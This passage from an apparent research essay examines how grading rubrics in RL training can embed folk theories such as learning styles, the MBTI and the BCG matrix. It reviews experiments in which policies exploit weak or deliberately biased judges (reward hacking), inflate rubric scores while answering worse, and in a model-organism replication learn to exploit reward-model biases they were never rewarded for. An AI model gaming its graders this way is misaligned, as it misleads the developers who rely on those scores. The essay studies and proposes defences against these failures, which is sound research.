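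Small teams cause another problem. McEntire (2025), in *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation*, simulates 994 engineers in teams of seven and finds that ranking within teams misclassifies many of them. A rule that condemns the bottom 15% costs each team about one member, so a strong team must give up someone who would have been safe in a weak one. (GRPO likewise compares each answer only with its own group.)

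A rubric that always rewards or always penalizes recommending forced ranking would misrepresent the evidence. A better criterion would reward an answer that includes a question about how much the employees depend on one another's work.

### Myers-Briggs types

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator is a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types using four either/or preferences, such as introversion or extraversion. Clearer Thinking's *MBTI-Style Personality Tests* (2025) notes that managers commonly use it when deciding whom to hire or promote. Using it this way assumes that a person's type predicts their job performance.

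The research on the questionnaire is extensive, but much of it does not address whether the results predict job performance. A questionnaire could measure introversion very accurately without helping an employer find a good accountant. Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, combined results from 193 studies. According to the Myers & Briggs Foundation's *From the Editor*, they calculated whether items on the same scale get consistent answers, how well the results agree with six other personality tests, and how common each type is. The Foundation's description does not mention job performance.

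The Myers & Briggs Foundation defends the test mainly on its consistency. It cites a 2002 meta-analysis that found overall reliability of 0.80 to 0.87, above the usual minimum of 0.70. The thinking versus feeling scale was less reliable, scoring as low as 0.64 in some studies. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the results random, but it doesn't support using types for staffing. To test that use, researchers would need to record applicants' types, hide them from the people making hiring decisions, and see whether the types predicted later performance.

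### What professionals reward in GDPval and APEX

Some professional rubrics mostly stick to facts and arithmetic, and if all of them did, these findings would not matter for training. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data, publishes a benchmark of professional work called APEX. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version by 137 experts in banking, consulting, law and medicine. Each consulting case has about 15 criteria, which an AI judge marks as pass or fail. The paper's sample rubric, for an investment banking task, has ten criteria, all of them figures with a margin of error, such as a return of 29.79%, plus or minus 0.3 points. A sample consulting task in Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents* likewise depends on three calculated figures.

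Anyone with the source files can check such numbers, so a folk theory can have little influence on them. But two samples can't show what the other criteria reward. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, a later test for AI agents, has 955 criteria. Searching them for the names of frameworks would be a quick first check.

Mercor has also used this kind of rubric for training. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on 874 expert-labeled tasks nearly doubled an open model's scores on the original APEX-Agents benchmark. In the published example, the trained model learned to check whether a company's payouts matched its shareholders' stakes, which the original model had assumed. This improvement shows that a few hundred professional tasks can change how a model works. Applied Compute, the company that ran the training, left the rubrics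 as the experts had written them, so any mistaken beliefs in them would also have gone into training.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relies more on professional judgment. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. For the 220 public tasks, other experts compared unlabeled work by models and humans, spending over an hour on each comparison. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

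GDPval's task writers also wrote detailed rubrics to guide these comparisons, according to Asthana, Saksena and Sahu's *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026). Other researchers now score models directly against those rubrics, as *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) does on 201 of the public tasks.

The experts in GDPval mostly rejected models' work because it ignored instructions, was poorly formatted or had inaccurate content. An expert can see these faults in the document itself, but can't tell from it whether a recommended strategy would have made money. An expert who trusts the BCG matrix could therefore prefer a report that uses it, even if no written criterion mentions it.

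Mercor's job posting *Management Consulting Expert* asks consultants to give feedback, on behalf of AI labs, on models' accuracy in "strategy frameworks (Porter's, MECE structuring, issue trees)." MECE is a rule for dividing a problem into parts that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Checking that a model applies a framework accurately is reasonable, but a model could place every product correctly in the BCG matrix and still recommend the wrong investment.

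Some rubrics for business tasks avoid naming frameworks. Asthana and colleagues had former consultants grade reports on five general qualities, such as accurate data and sound reasoning, and used MECE only to keep the criteria from overlapping. The guide for writing rubrics in *KWBench* (2026), a test of knowledge work, tells writers to "require mechanism, not observation" and to tie criteria to the facts of the case. This would penalize an answer that just calls Sunbars a Star, but it wouldn't necessarily catch one that explains how a large market share leads to high profits, because a mechanism can sound convincing and be wrong. The guide also tells writers to reward thinking that only an experienced practitioner would show when a task involves a senior role, though people also pick up their profession's folk theories through experience.

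### A rubric that asks for frameworks

At least one published rubric rewards business frameworks by name. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the work of financial analysts. When a question calls for deeper analysis, two AI judges score the answer on 12 indicators, including "framework completeness". The scoring guide gives this indicator 40 of 100 points and names SWOT, Porter's Five Forces, PEST and the BCG matrix. The 12 indicators fall into four groups, so the 100 points probably cover only one group, which would make frameworks worth about a tenth of the total score.

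These frameworks differ in how much they claim. SWOT (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats) and PEST (political, economic, social and technological factors) are sets of headings. They may help a reader find things, but filling them in doesn't commit the writer to a prediction. Porter's Five Forces is a theory of what makes an industry profitable, and the BCG matrix comes with advice on where to put money. A criterion that rewards all four in the same way doesn't distinguish between organizing information and making a prediction.

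FinReasoning is a benchmark, and nobody is known to have trained a model on its rubric. The following constructed example uses the choice between Digits and Sunbars to show what such training might reward. All three rubrics give 4 points for calculating the returns correctly. They divide the other 6 points as follows:

- The format rubric gives 4 points for a clear recommendation and 2 for showing the products in a BCG matrix.
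- The theory rubric gives 4 points for a clear recommendation and 2 if the recommendation follows from the products' positions in the matrix.
- The outcome rubric gives 4 points for recommending the more profitable investment and 2 for showing the matrix.

| Answer (all calculate the returns correctly) | Format rubric | Theory rubric | Outcome rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Digits, with no matrix | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
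| Shows the matrix but recommends Digits because it earns more | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Shows the matrix and recommends Sunbars because it is a Star | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Under the theory rubric, only the answer that loses the company money gets full marks. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, that answer would have an advantage of +1.41 and the two sound answers would have −0.71 each. The format rubric neither favors nor penalizes the bad recommendation. Only the outcome rubric gives the Sunbars answer the lowest score, which is possible because Armstrong and Brodie built a case with a known right answer.

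The 2 points for showing a matrix can be justified if the client asked for one, perhaps because the board already uses it to compare divisions. An answer without the matrix would then be incomplete. In that case the criterion assumes only that the client wants a matrix, which a grader can confirm from the conversation. The theory rubric also assumes that a product's position in the matrix predicts which investment will pay off.

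### Why results rarely settle the matter

Real companies seldom face a choice as clear as the one between Digits and Sunbars. A strategy can take years to succeed or fail, and in the meantime competitors, interest rates and the company's own managers change. Armstrong and Brodie cite a field study in which firms that used the BCG matrix had lower returns on capital than firms that didn't, but they point out that struggling firms may have turned to the matrix for help. Medicine has noisy outcomes too, but doctors can often randomly assign hundreds of similar patients to different treatments, whereas a company usually can't run the same merger twice.

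Hiring produces more data, because a large employer fills many similar jobs. But rubrics for hiring tasks don't necessarily use any of it. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test of recruitment AI, has a judge score analyses of how well a candidate fits a job. The judge gives up to 25 points each for reasonable strengths and weaknesses, supporting evidence, clear structure and professionalism. None of these criteria mentions personality types, but a judge relying on the theory behind Myers-Briggs could accept introversion as a reasonable weakness to list for a salesperson. A separate score compares the model's verdict on the candidate with a reference verdict, which protects against this only if the reference doesn't rest on the same assumption.

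The same gap could appear in an AI system that scores job interviews. If its rubric included "has a suitable personality for the role", the judge would have to rely on its own theory of which personalities suit which roles. The employer could later compare interview scores with job performance, but only for the people it hired. If the system rejected nearly every introvert who applied for a sales job, the employer would have almost no sales figures from introverts to test that theory.

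Even for the people it hired, the employer might have to rely on managers' ratings. A manager who thinks introverts can't sell may rate them lower for the same results. Forced ranking would distort the ratings further. At the company Bond studied, some employees were rated "Solid" only because there were too many nominees for the top ratings. A model trained to predict those ratings would have learned to undervalue similar employees.

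## Experiments that train models on flawed rubrics

Most of the doubtful premises in the education, nutrition and management rubrics come from prompts and benchmarks that, as far as anyone knows, have never been used to train a model. But several teams have trained models on rewards with other flaws, such as careless judging or a bias toward particular words, and measured what the models learned. None of these flaws is a folk theory, so each experiment tests only part of how a false premise could affect trained behavior.

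### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. They trained twice in each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and commonly used, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers on the same rubrics but did not affect training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both.

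Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Two other results suggest that the policy learned to exploit the weak judge. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's leveled off. And on HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. The rising exploitation rate alone doesn't establish this, because when a policy runs out of real improvements, judging errors make up a larger share of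 the remaining new credit even if they are no more frequent than before. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same divergence and proposes leaving out random criteria at each training step as a remedy. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the trained model's answers to a harder version of HealthBench. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

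Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same.

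### How much of the rubric a policy has absorbed

Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a second measure, the self-internalization gap, that needs no judge. It compares the policy with itself. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the same answers would be if the policy had seen only the prompt:

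$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\ell(y_i\mid x_i)-\ell(y_i\mid x_i,C_i)\big]$$

Here *y* is an answer, *x* the prompt, *C* the rubric, and ℓ the average log-probability per token. The team used ten answers to each of 300 prompts. Δ is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. If Δ is −0.3, a typical token is exp(−0.3) ≈ 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. If training raises Δ to −0.1, this rises to 90%, so the policy's answers depend less on whether it is given the rubric.

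In all four runs, Δ closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, Δ stopped improving in mid-training, probably because the policy was by then learning to satisfy the judge rather than the rubric. A developer could therefore use Δ to decide when to stop training, though the benefit was small in the comparison of three policy sizes. Stopping at the peak of Δ gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while relying on the training judge's score gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below.

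This measure would be misleading if the rubric rested on a false premise. A policy that sees "adapts to the student's learning style" in its instructions will tend to match its lessons to learning styles. If the policy learns to do this without seeing the rubric, Δ rises and training appears to be going well.

### Judging with and without the rubric

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained by the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without a rubric.

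The panel also scored each answer without the rubric, from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The trained model gained about 1.1 points on completeness but lost 2.9 on conciseness, 1.1 on relevance and 0.9 on factual correctness. Its answers became almost three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' structure caused these changes. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of content, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Listing every way an answer might mislead is nearly impossible for a rubric writer, who can more easily list the facts a good answer should contain.

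However, even the judges without a rubric had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favor the untrained model's shorter answers, and different instructions might have produced a smaller gap. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setup only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

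### Why a false premise would pass these tests

A folk theory in a rubric is a different problem from a judging error. Suppose a policy trained on the tutoring rubric explains division with a picture "because you are a visual learner". The weak judge and every member of the panel mark "adapts to the student's learning style" as met, because the answer does meet the criterion. This criterion therefore adds nothing to the exploitation rate. The scores of a weak and a strong judge would also rise together, without the divergence that Yang and colleagues use as their sign of reward hacking. Replacing the weak judge with a perfect one would only make the reward for learning styles more reliable.

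Judging without the rubric would help only if the judges objected to learning styles on their own. A judge that shares the belief may even prefer this answer because it seems more attentive to the student. Even if a judge knows the evidence against learning styles, it may fail to challenge the belief, as the chatbots tested by Richter and colleagues often did.

### Higher scores and worse answers

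*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to how a rubric's points are added up. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, with three runs of each setup. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the policy on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score uses the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, and the appropriateness score uses the shared consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

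With the usual weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters. It failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

When the score is a weighted sum, an answer can leave out a decision and make up the lost points on easier items. To measure this incentive before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, which is no more than the effect of rewording an answer without changing its meaning.

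The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, with points only if a whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 |
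| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids its points | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only by preventing the policy from learning much. Fine-tuning on RubricHub's sample answers, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training material wasn't the cause.

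Changing how the criteria were combined recovered between 32% and 38% of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that summing the criteria is one cause of the decline, but even the best of these rewards left the policy far below the untrained model. The researchers note that points still add up across groups, so a policy can still gain by adding material. The gaps in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could also account for some of the remaining decline.

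The harm also depended on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative writing. Judges without a rubric disagreed on science. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1%. Removing the rubric therefore doesn't make grading neutral, because each judge still applies its own standard.

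A weighted sum encourages a policy to collect easy points, such as those for the learning-style item in the tutoring rubric. A sentence about visual learners is easier to write than a good explanation of why dividing by one half makes a number bigger. Grouping criteria, so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, discourages a policy from skipping the important ones. But grouping could make the learning-style criterion more harmful, because it also penalizes skipping a criterion with a false premise. Suppose a developer combines the correct explanation (5 points), the student's mistake (3) and the learning style (2) into one group worth 10 points, and leaves the practice question (2) separate. An otherwise perfect answer that ignores the learning style then scores 2/12 ≈ 0.17, compared with 10/12 ≈ 0.83 under the sum.

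### Planting a bias in the judge

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to trace a change in the policy to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by planting a single known bias. They call their setup CHERRL. One judge grades each answer against the rubric, and another checks only for the planted feature. The reward is

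$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the biased reward had clearly separated from the clean one and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

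| Planted preference | Start of exploitation, instruction prompts | Start of exploitation, health prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | none | step 68 |
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Particular format | step 301 | none |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In five of those six, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within the next 100 steps. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a measure of answer quality. Training on the health prompts raised the score to 47.4 without a planted bias and lowered it to 36.1 with the bias toward self-praise.

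Wang and colleagues also compared how often each feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Blessing phrases on the health prompts were about equally common in both kinds of answer, and exploitation began at step 68. The other runs fit the same pattern. Six runs are few, but it is plausible that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training reinforces it along with them.

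If this holds for tutoring, a policy could learn early in training to mention students' learning styles. A tutor that mentions a student's learning style is probably also paying attention to the student in other ways, so the habit may be more common in good answers than in bad ones. Blessing phrases and planted formats each failed to spread in one setting, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their rarity there. Mentions of learning styles are unlikely to be rare when a student has called herself a visual learner.

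These runs are the most direct evidence that an unjustified preference in the reward can change what a policy does, since they differed from the clean runs only in the planted bias. The bonus was large, however. With α at 0.5, the planted feature added half a point to a reward in which a clean score above 0.5 counted as success, whereas the learning style in the tutoring rubric accounts for 2 of 12 points, or about 0.17. Wang and colleagues also tried 0.3 and 1.0. With the planted format, the rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps whatever the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing the format. GRPO's normalization, which can cancel much of a criterion's weight, may also have contributed.

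Rubrics can bias trained models even when nobody intends it. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that harmless-looking edits to a rubric can pass the usual checks and still shift a judge's preferences, along with the behavior of models trained on its choices.

### Biases that training never rewarded

A policy might also extend what it has learned to preferences that training never rewarded. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and then had teams of auditors investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

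The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In each pair, the "better" answer exploited more of the biases. They held back five biases and removed every example in which one of them applied or appeared.

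DPO also made the model exploit the five held-back biases more often, but training it only to imitate high-reward answers did not. This suggests that learning from comparisons between answers can teach a model more generally to produce what a judge rewards, while imitation may teach only the particular habits in the examples.

However, the model had read about the held-back biases in the documents. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a tutor rewarded for matching learning styles would begin to teach "left-brained" and "right-brained" pupils differently. It does make it plausible that a model could learn from reading many teaching rubrics that graders like certain theories, and then start to act on one that its own rubric never mentions. Nobody appears to have tested this with educational beliefs.

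### A tutor trained on learning styles

A search found no experiments in education that use reinforcement learning to reward a disputed theory, but it did not cover nutrition or management. The closest case is PACE, a mathematics tutor trained on dialogues built around learning styles (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *One Size doesn't Fit All*).

PACE uses a model of learning styles that Richard Felder and Linda Silverman published in 1988. The tutor reads a description of a student, infers the student's style and plans its teaching to match. For instance, a "sensory" learner gets physical objects and real-life examples, while an "intuitive" one looks for patterns. Liu and colleagues left out the distinction between visual and auditory learners because the tutor communicates only in text.

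Liu and colleagues created training data by having GPT-4 play both the tutor and the student. The students were six characters inspired by the children's television series *Recess*, and the questions came from a collection of grade-school math problems. Removing short and faulty conversations left 1,410, and the researchers used 1,200 of them to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate the tutor's lines.

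GPT-4 then ranked the answers of PACE and several other models on six criteria. For personalization, it was instructed to consider how well an answer took account of the student's learning style, and for consistency, to check whether answers fitted the learning styles the student had previously expressed. PACE did better than the other models on all six criteria, particularly personalization, engagement and inspiration.

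Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the steps that infer a student's learning style and plan the teaching around it. Its answers were less similar to the reference dialogues, scoring 32.7 on average compared with 34.6 for the full version. They take this as evidence that learning styles matter in education. But GPT-4 had written the reference dialogues using those same steps, so a tutor that follows them should score higher whether or not the theory is true. The assumption that learning styles matter also shaped the training data, the tutor and two of the grading criteria, and no real students took part.

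PACE shows that developers can train a tutor to act on a disputed theory and get excellent scores from a judge whose instructions assume the theory is true. But PACE never used those scores as a reward, so it can't show that a rubric would have produced the same behavior. In EduAlign, Song and colleagues did use reinforcement learning to reward personalization, but the general rubric they print doesn't name learning styles.

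CHERRL's design would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could train one tutor on a rubric with no item about learning styles, another on the same rubric with such an item, and a third with an item for building on what the student already knows. They could then count how often each tutor matches its teaching to a supposed style, including for students who never mention one. The comparison would need no pupils and only modest resources, since each of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues took about a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. Testing whether the learning-style item helps pupils learn would take longer because it requires a randomized trial.

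## Detecting contested assumptions

A developer with hundreds of grading criteria usually doesn't know which contested theory to look for, unlike researchers running the experiment just proposed. Developers usually check an AI judge by comparing its grades with those of human experts, but this comparison won't reveal an assumption that influences both sets of grades in the same way.

### Why agreement can mislead

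*ExplainRoute* (2026), a framework for testing programming tutors before release, includes a typical check. Three teaching assistants graded 200 responses with the same five-part rubric as the AI judge, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.57. Because both used the same rubric, the comparison would not have revealed a fault in it. In a tutoring benchmark from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, several teachers decide whether a moment in a lesson calls for support or for a harder challenge, and the majority view counts as the correct answer.

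Suppose researchers have tested 100 pairs of tutoring answers on pupils and know which answer in each pair teaches better. In 70 pairs, learning styles play no part. In the other 30, the worse answer matches the lesson to the pupil's supposed learning style. An experienced teacher who believes in learning styles picks the better answer in all of the first 70 pairs but the worse answer in all of the other 30. Two AI judges each pick the better answer in 63 of the first 70 pairs. In the other 30, Judge A favors the learning-styles answer as the teacher does, picking it 27 times, while Judge B never picks it.

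| | Agrees with the teacher | Picks the answer that teaches better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 66% |
| Judge B | 63% | 93% |

A developer who went by agreement would choose Judge A. Asking more teachers would hardly help, since most of them probably share the belief.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found a similar gap with real lessons. They had 16 models rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. They compared these ratings with those of trained observers and with the teachers' value-added scores, which estimate how much more a teacher's pupils learned in a year than expected. Models whose ratings agreed more with the observers' did not agree correspondingly more with the value-added scores, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to those scores.

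The models' ratings also matched one another more closely than they matched the observers' ratings. When Hardy and Kim counted only the ratings on which three models agreed, the match with learning gains often got worse. A panel of judges can therefore make a developer more confident without making the grades more accurate. Value-added scores are noisy and the transcripts cover only parts of lessons, so the study can't identify which beliefs skewed the models' ratings. But it is good evidence that agreement with experts is a poor substitute for data on learning.

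### Writing out each premise

The most direct test is to complete the sentence "Meeting this makes an answer better because..." for every criterion. For "adapts to the student's learning style", the completion is the matching hypothesis, which claims that students learn better when teaching matches their learning style. The developer then looks for the best review of that exact claim. Criteria that express only a preference don't need this check.

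Some assumptions are about what users will do. Many benchmarks for AI tutors reward scaffolding, which means guiding a student toward a solution in small steps. This assumes that students will follow the steps. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes that assumption explicit and tests it in 9,490 chats from benchmarks and real use. Real students followed the steps much less than assumed. They often ignored the tutor's plan and pursued their own goals, which Neagu and colleagues argue doesn't necessarily harm learning. Given this gap, a tutor's score on such a benchmark may be a poor guide to what happens with real students, though the result doesn't refute scaffolding itself.

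Checking premises is manageable for a short rubric, but at an hour per criterion, HealthBench's 48,000 criteria would take one person about 25 years. A developer could start with the criteria that apply to the most questions, or have a model draft the premises and flag doubtful ones. Someone would need to check the model's judgments too, since chatbots accept some myths even when asked about them directly.

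A reviewer who is sure that learning styles matter may see no reason to check the evidence, so requiring a source for every empirical premise is safer than requiring one only for those that seem doubtful. This test still covers only what the rubric's text reveals, so it would miss a judge that reads "tailors the explanation to this student" as a reference to learning styles.

### What RIFT covers

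Developers can also check a rubric against a list of known failures. For *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues compiled such a list by having experts criticize rubrics from five benchmarks until no new kinds of failure appeared. Independent annotators who applied the list agreed 87% of the time. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) defines the eight failures, and the last column below applies these definitions to the learning-styles criterion.

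| Failure | What is wrong | Would it flag "adapts to the student's learning style"? |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A term such as "clear" has no objective anchor | Possibly, because "adapts" is vague |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements | No |
| Ungrounded | The grader must verify something without a reference or procedure | Possibly, if the grader can't tell what the student's style is |
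| Misaligned or rigid | A criterion has the wrong goal, embeds an incorrect assumption or is needlessly strict | Only if the student never mentioned a style |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt requires | No |
| Hackable | Superficial features can earn a high score | Possibly, if mentioning visual learners is enough |
| Low signal | Good and bad answers get nearly the same score | No |
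| Redundant | Several criteria reward the same thing | No |

The "misaligned or rigid" category comes closest to covering false premises because it includes incorrect assumptions. But *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines these as assumptions about the context that the prompt doesn't support, such as the user's country or tools. If a student calls herself a visual learner, a criterion that assumes she is one fits the context. The criterion is wrong about how people learn, but none of the paper's detailed rules requires reviewers to consult research on that.

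Flagging a rubric for a different fault could lead to a fix that reinforces a contested theory. A reviewer who finds "adapts" too vague might add "for example, uses diagrams for visual learners", and the judge would then more consistently reward responses that apply the theory of learning styles.

The newer version by Aich and colleagues has nine failures. It separates "misaligned" from "rigid", drops "low signal" and adds badly chosen weights. It also measures whether each criterion belongs in the rubric by asking five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.5, whether the criterion is essential. If *n* of *N* experts say yes, the content validity ratio is

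$$\text{CVR}=\frac{n-N/2}{N/2}$$

If four of five simulated teachers considered learning styles essential, the criterion would get a fairly high ratio of 0.6. The ratio measures what the panel believes, so a shared belief raises it.

When GPT-5.4 applied the list to HealthBench Professional, it flagged 65% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, and Dixit and Hosseini found that different judges often flagged different criteria. Even if this label covered false premises, a developer would have to look for them among more than 700 flagged items. RIFT is useful for making grading clearer and more consistent, but a clear and consistent rubric can still rest on a false premise.

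### Pairs that differ only in the theory

To find out whether a judge favors a theory, a developer can show it pairs of answers that differ only in whether they use the theory. For example, both answers could draw the same bar cut into halves. One introduces it with "Since you're a visual learner, here's a picture", and the other with "Since halves are easy to count, here's a picture." If only one answer had a picture, the judge might prefer that answer because the picture was helpful.

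Suppose the judge prefers the learning-styles version in 130 of 200 pairs, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.65\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{200}}\approx0.65\pm0.07$$

or about 58% to 72%. A judge with no preference would choose each version about half the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A weaker preference is harder to detect. If the true rate were 55%, the developer would need nearly 400 pairs to get an interval that excluded 50%.

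The judge might favor any personal remark, even one unrelated to learning styles. A second set of pairs can test this with an irrelevant remark, such as "Since you play football, here's a picture." If the judge preferred the version with this remark in 124 of 200 pairs (62%), the first result would provide little evidence of a belief in learning styles. Each pair of answers should also appear in both orders, because *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found order biases in high-quality reward models.

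The rubric also affects what the test measures. If it names learning styles, a strong preference may only show that the judge follows instructions. If it has only a vague criterion about tailoring, the test shows how the judge interprets that criterion. With no rubric, the test shows the judge's own preferences.

This test needs only a few hundred judge calls and someone to write and check the pairs. It works even when the rubric never states the theory, but someone has to think of the theory first. The results also don't show whether the theory is true, because a judge should prefer answers that use a sound theory.

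### Removing a criterion

A preference matters for training only if it changes which answers get higher rewards. If the judge records a separate verdict for each criterion, a developer can easily measure the effect by dropping one criterion's points and recalculating the rewards.

In the original tutoring example, eight answers explain the division correctly and two of them mention the learning style. The full rubric ranks those two above the other six, so 12 of the 28 pairs of answers have a winner. Without the learning-styles criterion, all eight tie, so that criterion was the only thing the policy could learn from this group. In the group from earlier in training, where only half the explanations were correct, removing the criterion turns 6 of the 28 pairs into ties and reverses none.

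The developer should compare answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does, because comparing whole models can hide a rubric's effect on scores. Dixit and Hosseini split rubric criteria worded "at least one of the following" into separate items, each worth a share of the points, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points on the conversations that contained such criteria, but the ranking of six models stayed the same when they split all the bundled criteria.

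A small change in ranking after removing a criterion doesn't prove that the theory behind it has little influence, because another criterion may reward the same behavior, as could happen in EduBench. The developer would then have to remove both. If the judge gives only an overall grade, it also has to regrade every answer, and it may still apply the theory without the criterion. Removing a sound criterion changes rankings too, so this test is best for deciding which doubtful premises to investigate first.

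### Watching the policy during training

The next test is run on the policy instead of the judge. Developers save copies of a policy, called checkpoints, during training. They can give each checkpoint the same set of requests that assume the theory, like those Richter and colleagues wrote, and plot how often it accepts the assumption.

Suppose the policy accepts the contested assumption in 35% of 200 requests before training, 38% at step 100 and 61% at step 300. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the increase by step 100 could easily be chance, but the later increase is far too large for that. The developer would also need a training run without the learning-styles criterion to link the rise to it, since training might simply make the policy more agreeable. The test set should also include requests with sound assumptions, which the study by Richter and colleagues lacked.

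The classifier that sorts the replies only checks whether a reply matches the lesson to a supposed learning style without questioning the theory. It doesn't have to assess whether the theory is true, so its task is easier than the judge's.

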